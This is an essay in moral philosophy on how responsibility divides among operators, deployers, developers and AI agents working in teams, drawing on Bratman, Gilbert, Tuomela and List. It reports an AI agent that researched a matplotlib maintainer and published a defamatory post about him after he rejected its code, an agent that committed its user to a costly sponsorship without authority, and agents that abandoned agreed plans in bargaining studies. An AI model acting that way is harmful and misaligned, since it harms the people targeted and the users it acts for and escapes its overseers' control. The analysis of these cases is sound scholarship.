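# Moral responsibility in teams of humans and AI agents

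## Who is responsible when people and AI agents work as a team

When a person and an AI system work together and someone is harmed, it is often hard to say who is to blame. The person may have given only a loose instruction, the system may have done something nobody foresaw, and the companies that built it may never have heard of the task. Two older debates bear on this problem. Philosophers have long argued about whether a company or a nation can itself be guilty, over and above its members. H. D. Lewis called the idea "barbarous" in 1948 (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, 2005). In the more recent debate about machines, Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the less people can control what computers do, the less reasonable it is to hold those people responsible for it.

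A mixed team is a group of at least one human and at least one AI agent working on a common task. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own means and acting through tools such as a web browser or a command line.

### The matplotlib case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into the code. By early 2026 they were struggling with a flood of poor AI-written proposals, and they had made a rule that any new code needed a human who could vouch for it and show that they understood the change. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) recounts how, in February, an AI agent with an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the proposal as a matter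 of routine. The maintainers had also kept that task for beginners to learn on, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to do it himself.

The agent replied to the closure with a link to a blog post, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted at the time. The post was about 1,100 words long and had Shambaugh's name in the title. The agent had gone through his past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, and had searched the web for personal information about him. It described him as insecure and afraid that AI would make him worthless, called the rejection discrimination, and presented invented details as fact. It later apologised in the discussion thread and in a new post, but the original post stayed online and the agent went on sending code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed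 a link straight to its blog.

For several days nobody knew whose agent it was. Then its operator (the person who gives an AI agent its task and permissions or supervises it) came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their account. The operator had set the agent up with OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own machine, as a "social experiment" in whether it could help scientific software projects. They authorised it to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and respond to comments. They also told it to keep a blog and post often, so that they could follow its work there instead of fielding messages. When the agent reported that someone had mentioned it, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

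The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. (Between these denials they write that they *did* tell the agent what to say, presumably leaving out a "not" by mistake.) So the operator had authorised bug-fixing and public writing in general, while the agent chose the target, the research, the accusations and when to publish. No one reviewed the text, and the operator had set things up so that no one would need to. When the agent reported the bad reception, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the attack.

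A file called SOUL.md may be part of the explanation. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an OpenClaw agent reads this file at the start of every session, and it sets out the agent's personality, values and manner of speaking. Rathbun's copy called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included the lines "Don't stand down", "Champion Free Speech" and "Don't be an asshole". It contained no instructions to be malicious and none of the elaborate tricks used to get around a model's safety training. It is unclear who wrote all of it, because the file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared or changed.

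Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval at 75%, the chance that the operator directed or approved it at 20%, and the chance that there was no agent, only a human pretending to be one, at 5%. His best evidence is an activity log, assembled with a reader's help, which shows that the account worked day and night for 59 hours and that the attack appeared eight hours in. The log is good evidence that software was doing the work, but weaker evidence that nobody told it to attack, since the operator could have sent a message at any point and no one outside has seen the agent's own logs. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* found some of the reaction too credulous. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reported that the operator had deleted the agent's virtual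 machine and server, leaving its internal structure unrecoverable, so how the attack came about may never be settled.

### Operator, deployer and developer

Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for its user to act on, an agent takes a goal, breaks it into smaller goals, picks a tool for each, checks the result and continues. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes agents in 2026 that rework whole codebases, keep a memory between sessions, and send messages for their users over WhatsApp or Slack. Sometimes they also make commitments on their users' behalf. In one case, which Yao takes from the *New York Times*, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

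An agent usually has a deployer and a developer as well as an operator. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use and sets the conditions of its use, and the developer is the organisation that trains or builds it. If a doctor uses a diagnostic agent at work, the doctor is the operator, the hospital is the deployer, and a software company is the developer.

Responsibility is harder to divide in the matplotlib case. One anonymous person was both operator and, in effect, deployer. The developers included the makers of OpenClaw and several AI companies, because the operator kept switching between models from different providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh writes that in theory whoever deployed the agent is responsible for it, but in practice nobody can find out whose computer it runs on. He may overstate this, but anyone could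 start an OpenClaw agent without registering it anywhere. Legal scholars have begun to treat such agents as a separate class. A law article whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) considers agents with no identifiable developer or deployer, and finds that five liability doctrines all fail in such cases because there is nobody to hold liable.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

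People who argue about a case like this often use "responsibility" to mean different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that moral responsibility overlaps with causality, role-responsibility, blameworthiness and liability. Distinguishing these four removes much of the apparent disagreement.

Causing is the easiest of them to satisfy. The agent caused the attack, but so did the operator's set-up, the training of the underlying models and Shambaugh's own decision to close the proposal. If he had accepted the code, there would have been no post, but hardly anyone would conclude that he was at fault.

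A role or duty exists before anything goes wrong, as a lifeguard's does on a quiet day. Matplotlib's rule created such a role for a human who understands the code and stands behind it, but in Rathbun's case nobody filled it. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, counts this duty of care as a separate dimension of responsibility, alongside being the author of an act (and liable for it) and owing others a justification. In Buddeberg's view, the current discussion of AI concentrates on authorship and liability, and to some extent on justification. It therefore leaves out the duty of care, the dimension on which the operator looks weakest.

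Blameworthiness means deserving blame for a past act or outcome, and praiseworthiness is its counterpart. Liability is a legal duty to pay or make good, and it can exist without blameworthiness. An employer, for example, may owe compensation for a driver's carelessness even if the employer hired, trained and supervised the driver well. Philosophers use the term "remedial responsibility" for a similar moral responsibility to repair a harm and prevent the next one, regardless of who was at fault. In the February 2026 case, most of the repair fell to the victim, who spent hours that same day writing his own account before the agent's version could become accepted. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator's apology began with "if". Whether the operator or any of the companies would owe damages is a legal question, and Yao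 uses the case as a test of tort law.

The four can thus fall on different parties. The agent wrote the attack, the operator neglected a duty, and a company could in principle have to pay without having done anything wrong. A second incident in the same week shows how much easier it is to assign responsibility when the parties are closely connected. The news site Ars Technica published an article about the affair with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The reporter, whose job it was to check them, apologised and took responsibility, and the site withdrew the article and admitted the error. Shambaugh observes that readers knew whom to be unhappy with.

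### What it takes to deserve blame

Most accounts of blameworthiness share some version of three conditions. The agent must have had control over the act, must have known or been able to know what it was doing, and must be able to recognise moral considerations and act on them, a capacity called "moral grasp" here.

Accounts of moral responsibility divide its conditions differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing splits control into a causal connection to the outcome and the freedom to choose. It does not list moral understanding separately, perhaps because adult humans can usually be assumed to have it. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, cannot assume this because his candidates include companies and robots. He requires "moral agency" (acting on goals, plus the capacity to make judgments about right and wrong and be guided by them), "relevant information"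 or reasonable access to it, and "free choice". Many animals pursue goals, but we do not blame them because they cannot judge what they do as permissible or impermissible.

The operator of MJ Rathbun is presumably an ordinary adult, so their moral grasp is not in doubt. They also had control, in the sense that they could have asked to see posts before publication or switched the agent off. Whether they meet the knowledge condition is harder to settle. By their own account they did not know about the attack beforehand, but List requires only "reasonable access" to that knowledge, and they could have read the draft. It is less clear whether they should have expected an attack. If they wrote the combative lines themselves, Shambaugh regards the attack as a predictable result of negligence or apathy. If the agent became combative by rewriting its own file, it is harder to say that they should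 have foreseen the attack, although they had let a self-editing system publish without supervision. The six days after the attack are much easier to judge, because the operator knew by then that there was a problem. Whatever blame they deserve for leaving the agent running does not depend on who wrote the file.

The agent, by contrast, had the information and, in some sense, the control, but people dispute whether it had moral understanding.

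List and the philosopher Philip Pettit adapted the conditions to groups in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. As Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, sets them out, a group is responsible when:

- it faces a normatively significant choice, one between doing right and doing wrong;
- it has the understanding and the evidence needed to judge its options;
- it has the control needed to choose between them.

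Volkswagen's breach of emissions law meets all three conditions. The company faced a choice with real harm to others at stake, could work out what that harm was, and could have obeyed the law. Piovarchy thinks the conditions still excuse too much. He imagines a company whose founding rules forbid it to count environmental damage as a reason for anything. Such a company cannot make the right choice for the right reasons, so on List and Pettit's account it is not to blame, yet to many people it seems blameworthy precisely because it is built to ignore the damage. A defender of the account can answer that the blame belongs to whoever wrote the rules. The same answer would naturally apply to someone who sets up an AI agent to publish without review.

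### Two questions that need separate answers

Whether the team is responsible as a collective is a separate question from how blame divides among the people who operate, deploy and build the system, and perhaps the system itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on collective responsibility likewise treats the guilt of groups and the guilt of their members as separate controversies.

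When an organised group is responsible for something, its members are not necessarily responsible too. Virginia Held explained why in 1970, in an argument that List takes up. If a random collection of people is responsible for something, we can conclude that each of them is, because the collection is nothing more than those people. An organised group also includes a method of reaching decisions, and that method can produce a decision that cannot be attributed to any particular member. Members may still deserve blame for knowingly and voluntarily carrying out the group's decisions, authorising them, or designing the organisation. But List sees no reason why their shares of responsibility should always add up to the group's.

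The inference also fails in the other direction, because the members of a team can share plenty of blame even if the team is not a collective agent. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people can cooperate, and even share intentions, without creating a further agent, as when villagers provide a public good together. The operator and MJ Rathbun were a mixed team because they worked on a common task, fixing bugs in scientific software. It does not follow that they carried out the attack together, and if the operator is telling the truth, it is hard to see in what sense they did. Someone may deserve blame for the attack whether or not they carried it out together.

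The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding who is responsible when many people each contributed a little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing recounts a standard example, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a slow response to accident reports all played a part, and investigators found it hard to blame any single person.

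A responsibility void occurs when a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. The 1987 sinking of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which List discusses following Pettit, may come close. Almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found the operating company sloppy at every level, yet no individual was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the disaster.

A responsibility gap is a harm for which blame seems called for, although no individual or group meets the conditions for deserving it. List describes a freak stampede in a town centre that hurts people although the pedestrians, the police and the local government did nothing wrong. This is not a responsibility gap, because blame does not seem called for. List uses "gap" and "void" more or less interchangeably, but the distinction is worth keeping because in a void, unlike a gap, a group is still to blame.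 Matthias argues that learning machines produce gaps.

The matplotlib case looked like a responsibility gap while the operator was hidden, but afterwards it looked much more like a problem of finding the person responsible. The operator could have read the post and chose not to. There is a case for a real gap only if the agent rewrote its own instructions in a way no sensible operator would have expected. Even then, the gap would cover the writing of the attack but not the six days that followed.

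## Whether a person and an AI system can share an intention

MJ Rathbun's operator wanted bugs fixed, and the agent went looking for bugs to fix, but that alone does not mean they were fixing bugs together. Two strangers walking side by side may watch each other to avoid a collision, and they may look just like two friends, but only the friends are taking a walk together. Philosophers usually explain the difference by a joint intention, which makes several agents' conduct something they do together. Joint intention matters for blame because a partner in a joint act may have to answer for all of it, including the parts that others carried out.

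### Bratman's conditions

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the most influential account of shared intention, which Yao's *Acting with AI* applies to tort law. He builds a shared intention out of individuals' ordinary intentions and beliefs, without a group mind. Bratman identifies intentions by the role they play. A person who intends to paint the house stops debating whether to paint it, rules out conflicting plans, and starts planning how to do it, such as by finding a ladder. Blomberg and Hindriks explain in *Collective Responsibility and Acting Together* that a shared intention plays a similar role between people, coordinating what they do and guiding their bargaining over how to do it. Bratman claims only that his conditions are enough for a shared intention, so an AI system that fails to meet one of them could perhaps still share an intention in some other way.

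The core condition, which Blomberg and Hindriks think is probably also necessary, is that each party intends that *we* do the thing, and that we do it through both our intentions. If two people share an intention to rob a bank, one of them cannot plan to handcuff the other to the entrance to delay the police, because that would bypass the other's agency. Nor can one plan to trick the other into an armed robbery when the other has agreed only to an unarmed one.

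An AI agent has something that works like a goal. It chooses ways to reach it, tries again after a failure and drops options that get in the way. Some philosophers would require more of an intention, such as conscious experience, but Bratman's method gives no obvious reason to. It is harder to find in an AI agent an intention that "we" act together. An agent told to fix bugs can aim to get them fixed without having any interest in whether its operator plays a part. A coding assistant that leaves some of the work for its user, and helps when the user gets stuck, comes closer to having such an intention.

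The condition can also fail on the human side. Operators can swap an agent's underlying model mid-task, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, or rewrite its instructions overnight. Doing that to a human partner would bypass their agency about as thoroughly as the handcuffs. An operator who does this to an agent is treating it as equipment, whatever its abilities.

Bratman also requires that the parties intend their subplans to mesh, meaning that their more detailed plans can all be carried out together. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) discusses his example of two people painting a house. If one wants it red all over, the other wants it blue, and neither will give way, they have no shared cooperative activity, even if the house gets painted. Their plans must be compatible but need not be identical.

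Agents often meet this condition, sometimes too easily. An operator who hands over a task and goes to bed has hardly any subplan for the agent's to conflict with. But intending that the subplans mesh involves caring whether they do, and MJ Rathbun's operator showed little sign of caring.

Sharing an intention also requires persistence, meaning that each party's intention must depend on the other's continuing, and each must believe that it does. If one friend loses interest in the walk, the other can no longer intend that they walk together. Between a person and an AI agent, this dependence is usually one-way, because the agent stops when the operator stops it, but the operator can carry on with a different model. A more capable agent might be harder to replace, so the condition fails because of how people use present systems, not because of what a joint intention is.

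For a shared intention to become a shared activity, each party must also keep adjusting its plans and actions to what the other does. Current AI agents do this well. They take corrections, answer questions and change course, often faster than a human colleague would.

Finally, all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that each party knows about the other's intention, knows that the other knows, and so on. Within one session, a shared transcript is a fair substitute. Across sessions, the agent has only what its files preserve, and its operator may not know what those files now contain. This may be the least damaging condition to fail, since Blomberg and Hindriks argue that people could jointly rob a bank without common knowledge of their intentions.

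### Agents that agree on a plan and then drop it

An intention also has to last until it is time to act. *When Plans Collide*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests this by dividing Bratman's theory into three stages. Agents first have to learn what they need to know about their partner, then negotiate and commit to one shared plan, and finally follow it. In the study, pairs of language-model agents played a bargaining game. Each agent could find the best solution alone, but the pairs consistently failed to reach it. They failed at every stage, as agents disclosed too little, settled on proposals that neither had the information to judge, and abandoned agreements when it was time to act.

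Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, give detailed figures for a game of the same design. Two agents buy from a common stock of resources such as wood and stone. Each has its own budget and private projects, such as turning three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. In each of four rounds, they exchange up to five messages apiece and then buy simultaneously, without seeing each other's orders. If their combined orders exceed the stock of any resource, both get nothing for that round. The researchers used only scenarios that every model had solved alone on the first attempt when given all the information. The 720 games paired Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash with themselves and with each other.

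Talking raised pairs' earnings from 18% to 63% of the best joint reward in the most competitive games, where that reward was half the sum of what each agent could have earned alone. Yet pairs that could talk reached the best joint outcome in only a third of these rounds, and in about 70% of rounds even when their goals were fully compatible. An obvious joint plan for the competitive games is to take turns getting the larger share, but hardly any pair kept this up for four rounds.

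The broken agreements bear most directly on joint intention. A language model labelled the transcripts, and its labels matched those of human annotators moderately well. It identified an abandoned agreement in 17% of all rounds and in 42% of the rounds where the pair ordered too much. In some cases, the agent that had proposed a split worked out a new allocation from scratch without mentioning its proposal in its private reasoning. In others, the agent switched after noticing that it could earn more. When the researchers showed both agents each other's projects from the start, misunderstandings fell from 37.5% of rounds to 1%, but abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%.

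On Bratman's view, an intention is supposed to rule out conflicting options later. An agreement that drops out of the agent's reasoning before the purchase no longer rules out anything, so these agents sometimes failed to hold an *individual* intention, let alone a joint one. The switch to a better-paying option is more ambiguous, because people also break agreements for money. Yao and colleagues say they have not distinguished agents that lost the plan from agents that rationally defected, and they tested no human pairs. They also tested no flagship models, so their failure rates are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026.

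Some evidence suggests that difficulty with plans is a weakness of particular systems rather than of AI agents in general. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, adds one module to language agents that tracks the other party's perspective and preferences and another that sets goals for each round. The design draws on research into how shared intentions support human collaboration. If engineers can supply the missing memory and planning from outside, this difficulty is no reason to think that AI agents can never share a plan.

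Good coordination does not prove a joint intention either. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to resolve conflicts, mostly over who should take which goal, without negotiating. With five of the seven models tested, the agents agreed on more than 90% of conflicts in the first round. They coordinated their choices without forming a joint plan, much as the strangers on the pavement do.

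### Gilbert and Searle

Margaret Gilbert thinks that no combination of individual intentions amounts to a joint intention. In her 1990 paper on walking together, she argues that people who set out on a walk together have each expressed their readiness to do so and have thereby made a joint commitment. She calls the result "a pool of wills which is dedicated, as one, to that goal" (quoted in Blomberg and Hindriks). Neither walker can cancel the commitment alone, and each owes it to the other to honor it. If one strides ahead without a word, the other has a standing to rebuke them that a passer-by lacks. These obligations come from the commitment itself and hold even between people who have jointly committed to robbing a bank.

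An AI agent can take the outward steps of sharing an intention, such as saying that it is ready, agreeing to a division of work, and reminding its user to send a promised file. It is much less clear that the user owes the agent the file. A user who quits halfway through a shared task may waste an afternoon's work, but few people would say they had wronged the agent. MJ Rathbun's post about Shambaugh had the form of a rebuke, but Shambaugh had never committed himself to anything with the agent.

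Better memory would make an agent more reliable at keeping agreements, but it would not show that anyone could owe the agent anything. The obligations Gilbert describes are not ordinary moral ones, so an agent's lack of moral understanding might not exclude it. People also owe things to companies, which presumably have no feelings, although a company has members who can complain on its behalf. The main obstacle is therefore Gilbert's condition itself, more than the limits of present systems. Whether an AI could ever meet that condition depends on whether it could have claims on people.

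John Searle also denies that collective intentions reduce to individual ones, as *Intention as Commitment toward Time* notes, but he puts the collective element inside each person's head. For Searle, a we-intention is a basic attitude of the form "we intend to do this". Because the attitude is in one person's head, that person can have it even if the partner does not share it or does not exist. An operator could therefore sincerely we-intend to fix bugs with an agent that intends nothing. Searle would probably have regarded this as the normal case, since he argued for decades that running a program is not enough for understanding or intention.

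### Alpöge and Claude

MJ Rathbun's operator barely took part in the agent's work, so the case is a poor test of what people and AI systems can do together at their best. A better test is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI system, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, it is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four machine checks on the proof, and all finished without errors.

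Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces much of Alpöge's own account. Alpöge and Claude were working, at Alpöge's direction, on combining two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting. Alpöge then steered towards a situation in the real problem that resembled the simplified one. From there Claude increasingly took the lead and, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". He was most impressed by Claude's suggestion that, for a sum of length X, a chain of technical constructions called theta lifts should be √X links long. Alpöge released the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics around it.

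Most of Bratman's conditions seem well satisfied here. Alpöge intended that he and Claude prove the theorem, partly through Claude's efforts, and he writes "we" throughout. Their subplans meshed, since he supplied a line of attack and Claude did the technical work it needed. For weeks, each responded to what the other produced. Alpöge could not follow every step, but this does not matter, because partners need compatible plans, not full knowledge of each other's part. For example, a surgeon and an anaesthetist can operate together without being able to do each other's jobs.

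The remaining difficulty is whether Claude met the intention condition. Its behaviour is equally consistent with that of a partner who intended that they prove the theorem together and that of a system that pursued the goal Alpöge set and treated his messages as useful information. To tell these apart, one would want to know what Claude would have done if its own aims had conflicted with Alpöge's part in the work, for instance if it had found a route that made his ideas unnecessary. Neither the success of the proof nor the Lean checks, which concern only the mathematics, can settle this.

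Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that the AI could not have done it alone and that a brilliant mathematician "drove a deeply collaborative process". This claim is about who contributed what, but two parties can share an intention without contributing equally, and even a large contribution does not prove that they shared one. Anthropic describes a contrasting case from August 2026, in which a member of staff asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, left the mathematics to it and mostly sent encouragement. Claude did not prove the hypothesis but found a different new result on the way, which it volunteered to write up. The staff member wanted the hypothesis proved and was glad to help, but had almost no mathematical plan for Claude's plan to mesh with. On Bratman's account, this looks more like delegation than the work with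 Alpöge does, even though Claude did more of the thinking.

### Partners who are not equals

Some philosophers require less of the machine. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) distinguishes several levels of agency. The most basic is pursuing a goal in response to one's surroundings, as a simple robot does when it searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. A more advanced agent also follows rules. A supervised agent, one level higher, does this under an authority that can stop it or take over. Responsible agents, higher still, can understand criticism and either defend or change their conduct. Nyholm places self-driving cars at the level of supervised agency, alongside small children.

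Nyholm argues that whether supervised agency counts as collaboration depends on who set the goal. A child who plays with toys while its parents watch is acting on its own, but a child who rakes leaves at a parent's request, with the parent checking the result, is working with the parent, even if the child does nearly all the raking. A self-driving car does not choose its destination or write the traffic rules, so Nyholm regards the drive as a collaboration between the car and the people in charge of it. He holds those people responsible, just as an adult who initiates a bank robbery with a child is responsible even if the child holds the gun.

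The people in charge may be the car's passengers or its makers. In 2016 one of Google's test cars hit a bus, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. Later that year a driver died in a Tesla on autopilot, and Tesla said that the customer is always in control and responsible. Nyholm suggests approaching such cases with a set of questions rather than a formula. The questions are who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, who understands how it works, who owns it and what roles the people have.

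This account is a sensible guide to finding the responsible humans, but it uses the word "collaboration" too broadly. A robot vacuum cleaner pursues a goal its owner set, stays within its boundaries and stops on command, yet few owners think they are cleaning the floor together with it. The account also depends on people supervising the machine. Nyholm accepts that a robot nobody can control would not be a collaborator and might leave a real responsibility gap. MJ Rathbun falls in between, since its operator had control but hardly used it.

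The philosopher Anna Strasser has developed a related proposal with more attention to the partner's abilities. Adults and small children do things together long before the children can meet conditions as demanding as Bratman's, and the adult makes up for what the child lacks. Strasser suggests that some interactions between people and machines are asymmetric joint actions of this kind, in which the artificial partner has to meet weaker conditions than the human one. This describes Alpöge and Claude better than comparing them to a man using a calculator. But the comparison with children is imperfect, since adults treat a toddler as a partner partly because the toddler is learning to become one and will soon object to doing an unfair share of the work.

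A deeper objection is that an AI system is not a genuine partner because it cannot give reasons for what it does or demand them from others. Nyholm says that a self-driving car cannot discuss the reasons for its actions. He also thinks that giving reasons puts people on a roughly equal footing, because they owe each other justifications and cannot simply give orders. Supervised agency does not inherently involve this equality.

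The objection describes what machines can produce less accurately now than it did in 2017. MJ Rathbun's posts gave many reasons, both for its own conduct and against Shambaugh's. But Nyholm's responsible agents must also *understand* criticism and be able to change their conduct because of it. MJ Rathbun left the attack online even after apologising, and the reasons it gave may have had little to do with what produced its behaviour. Other agents do change their behaviour when someone explains what they did wrong. An agent that did so reliably, in new situations and without being ordered to, would have much of what machines lack according to the objection. It would still lack the standing that Gilbert describes, unless its users came to owe it reasons too.

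### What acting together adds to blame

Suppose that a person and an AI system can sometimes act together, at least in the asymmetric sense. To test what this would change, Blomberg and Hindriks compare two bank robberies. In the first, two partners share an intention to rob a bank and its customers, and one threatens the tellers while the other threatens the customers. In the second, two robbers who have never spoken are watching the same bank. One wants the money and the other wants the customers' jewellery, but neither dares to go in alone. Each works out the other's plan and goes ahead, counting on the other to do the same.

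Blomberg and Hindriks argue that in both cases each robber is responsible for the whole outcome, because each knowingly helped to bring all of it about. So shared responsibility does not require a joint intention. An operator who uses an agent knowing that it will probably do something harmful cannot avoid responsibility by showing that the two had no joint intention.

Blomberg and Hindriks think that the partners normally deserve more blame than the strangers because blame depends on the will behind the act. Each partner intends the whole robbery and has usually committed to it more deeply than the strangers have. Each also intends that the other's bad intention succeed, and so becomes complicit in the other's wrongdoing as well as responsible for their own. The partners are also more likely to succeed, since each will help if the other runs into trouble, but that does not make them more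 blameworthy. A skilled sniper who kills someone is no more to blame than a clumsy marksman who was just as intent on killing the victim and happened to hit. Blomberg and Hindriks admit that the underlying intuition is not very strong, and only some of the people to whom they described the cases shared it.

Only part of this argument applies when the partner cannot deserve blame. A person who carefully plans a fraud with an AI agent may show the same deep commitment as one who plans it with a friend, since that commitment depends only on the person. But if the agent lacks moral understanding, it has no ill will and does nothing wrong in the relevant sense, so the human has no second wrongdoer to be complicit with. Getting the agent to pursue the bad end can still reveal the human's determination, but so can buying better tools. An adult who recruits a child for a robbery does seem worse than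 one who works alone, though largely because the adult wrongs the child. That reason applies to an AI agent only if people can wrong it.

The agent's part in the harm does not reduce the human's blame either. Blomberg and Hindriks reject the idea that every bad outcome comes with a fixed amount of blame to be divided among the participants. They imagine someone who causes harm together with other people, then replace those people with advanced robotic devices while keeping the person's intention and contribution the same. The person seems just as blameworthy. This argument is a good reply to an operator who says that the AI caused half the harm, but it does not show that delegating a task leaves blame unchanged, because delegation changes what the person contributes and often what they know.

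All these arguments about extra blame concern people who intend the harm. A joint intention to fix bugs does not become a guilty one because the agent attacks someone while pursuing it. So if MJ Rathbun's operator is telling the truth, any blame they deserve for the attack is for carelessness, whether the agent was their partner or their tool.

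## Reasoning as a group: the we-mode

Bratman explains acting together by what each partner intends. The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela started from the group instead. In his view, people can think and act in the I-mode, as private persons, or in the we-mode, as group members who work out what the group should do and then do their part. The we-mode might suit AI agents better than joint intention does, because a machine can be good at finding the best plan for a whole team. Tuomela also used the we-mode to argue that a group can itself be responsible for what it does.

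### The marks of the we-mode

Tuomela identifies three distinguishing features of the we-mode and defends them in *Response to Kirk Ludwig’s paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning*. One is that members act for a group reason, such as their club's decision to paint its clubhouse. A member can act for this reason without personally caring whether the clubhouse gets painted.

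Another mark of the we-mode is the collectivity condition, which Tuomela and Mäkelä (2016), in *Group Agents and Their Responsibility*, compare to being in the same boat. If the goal is satisfied for one member, it is necessarily satisfied for all, because there is only one goal. The remaining mark is collective commitment, which means that members are committed to each other and to the group's ethos (its basic goals, views, norms and practices). They normally need the group's permission to drop out.

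People building a bridge in the we-mode have a single goal, which each takes on as a member of the group: "our goal is to build the bridge". If each of them instead privately wants the bridge built for the group's sake, they are in what Tuomela calls the pro-group I-mode. They then have matching personal goals, and each can give theirs up without asking anyone. Wanting the best for a group is therefore not enough to be in the we-mode. The two kinds of group would look the same on most days, and the difference would show only when a builder found something better to do.

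### The Hi-Lo game

A simple game shows what the we-mode adds to goodwill. Two players each choose High or Low at the same time, without talking. The numbers show what each player gets.

| | Other player chooses High | Other player chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose High** | 2 each | 0 each |
| **You choose Low** | 0 each | 1 each |

People find this easy. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, report an experiment in which 54 of 56 students chose the better option when it paid ten times as much as the other, and just as many chose it when it paid only a ninth more.

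Standard game theory cannot explain why they are right. It says that a rational player chooses the best reply to what she expects the other player to do. If she thinks the other will choose High with probability p, High earns her 2p on average and Low earns her 1 − p, so she should choose High if p is above 1/3. But the theory doesn't determine p, because the other player is equally rational and is trying to work out the same thing about her. Both will choose High if both expect High, and both will choose Low if both expect Low. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that each player's choice is a best reply to the other's. Each player controls only her own move, so neither can choose the equilibrium they both prefer, even though it seems the obvious choice.

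Making the players care about the group does not help. If each wants the highest total, the payoffs become 4, 2 and 0, and there are still two equilibria. In another paper, *Theories of Team Agency* (2007), Gold and Sugden show that the same problem appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In their example, both players get 8 if they cooperate and 6 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0. If each player cares only about the average, cooperating together is worth 8, defecting together is worth 6, and a mismatch is worth 5. The game becomes a version of Hi-Lo, in which nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, but a player who expects the other to defect should still defect.

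The economist Michael Bacharach's solution was to change the question from "what should I do?" to "what should we do?" A player who uses this team reasoning compares pairs of choices, sees that it is best for both players to choose High, and does her part. Gold and Sugden set out team reasoning as an argument. Its premises are that I belong to a group, that every member thinks of the group as a single agent, that every member wants the same measure of success to be as high as possible, and that one combination of actions is uniquely best by that measure. If all this is common knowledge, I should do my part in that combination. In *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning*, Hakli, Miller and Tuomela (2010) connected Bacharach's theory with Tuomela's and argued that Bacharach's mathematical results support the view that the we-mode cannot be reduced to the I-mode.

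The philosopher Kirk Ludwig objected that if two people both want the best for their group, and both know that one pair of choices is uniquely best, each already knows what to do. Tuomela replied that in the I-mode each person still chooses as an individual, and so can never be quite sure what the other will do. He also relied on Bacharach's proof that both choosing Low remains an equilibrium for players who merely favour the group, but not for team reasoners.

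Best-reply reasoning does not allow the step from "this pair is best for us" to "so I should do my part", and a player who takes it without further evidence about her partner is already reasoning as a team. Ludwig is right, though, that the step is short, and his objection shows how little team reasoning requires. It is a rule for drawing conclusions that contains nothing about permission or obligation, so a programmer could give it to a machine.

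Bacharach also considered players who are unsure whether their partner reasons as a team. Suppose each player reasons as a team with probability ω and otherwise defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, if team reasoners cooperate, the expected average payoff is 8ω² + 10ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)², compared with 6 if everyone defects. Cooperating is therefore the better policy only if ω is more than 1/2. With an AI partner, a person may be able to estimate ω by reading the AI's instructions.

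### Hakli's plan for people and robots

In *Cooperative Human–Robot Planning with Team Reasoning*, Hakli (2016) proposes building this kind of reasoning into robots. Many planning methods start with a plan for each agent and then adjust the plans until they fit together. Hakli's method starts with the best plan for the whole team. Each member takes their part from that plan and carries it out, watching the others and helping if something goes wrong.

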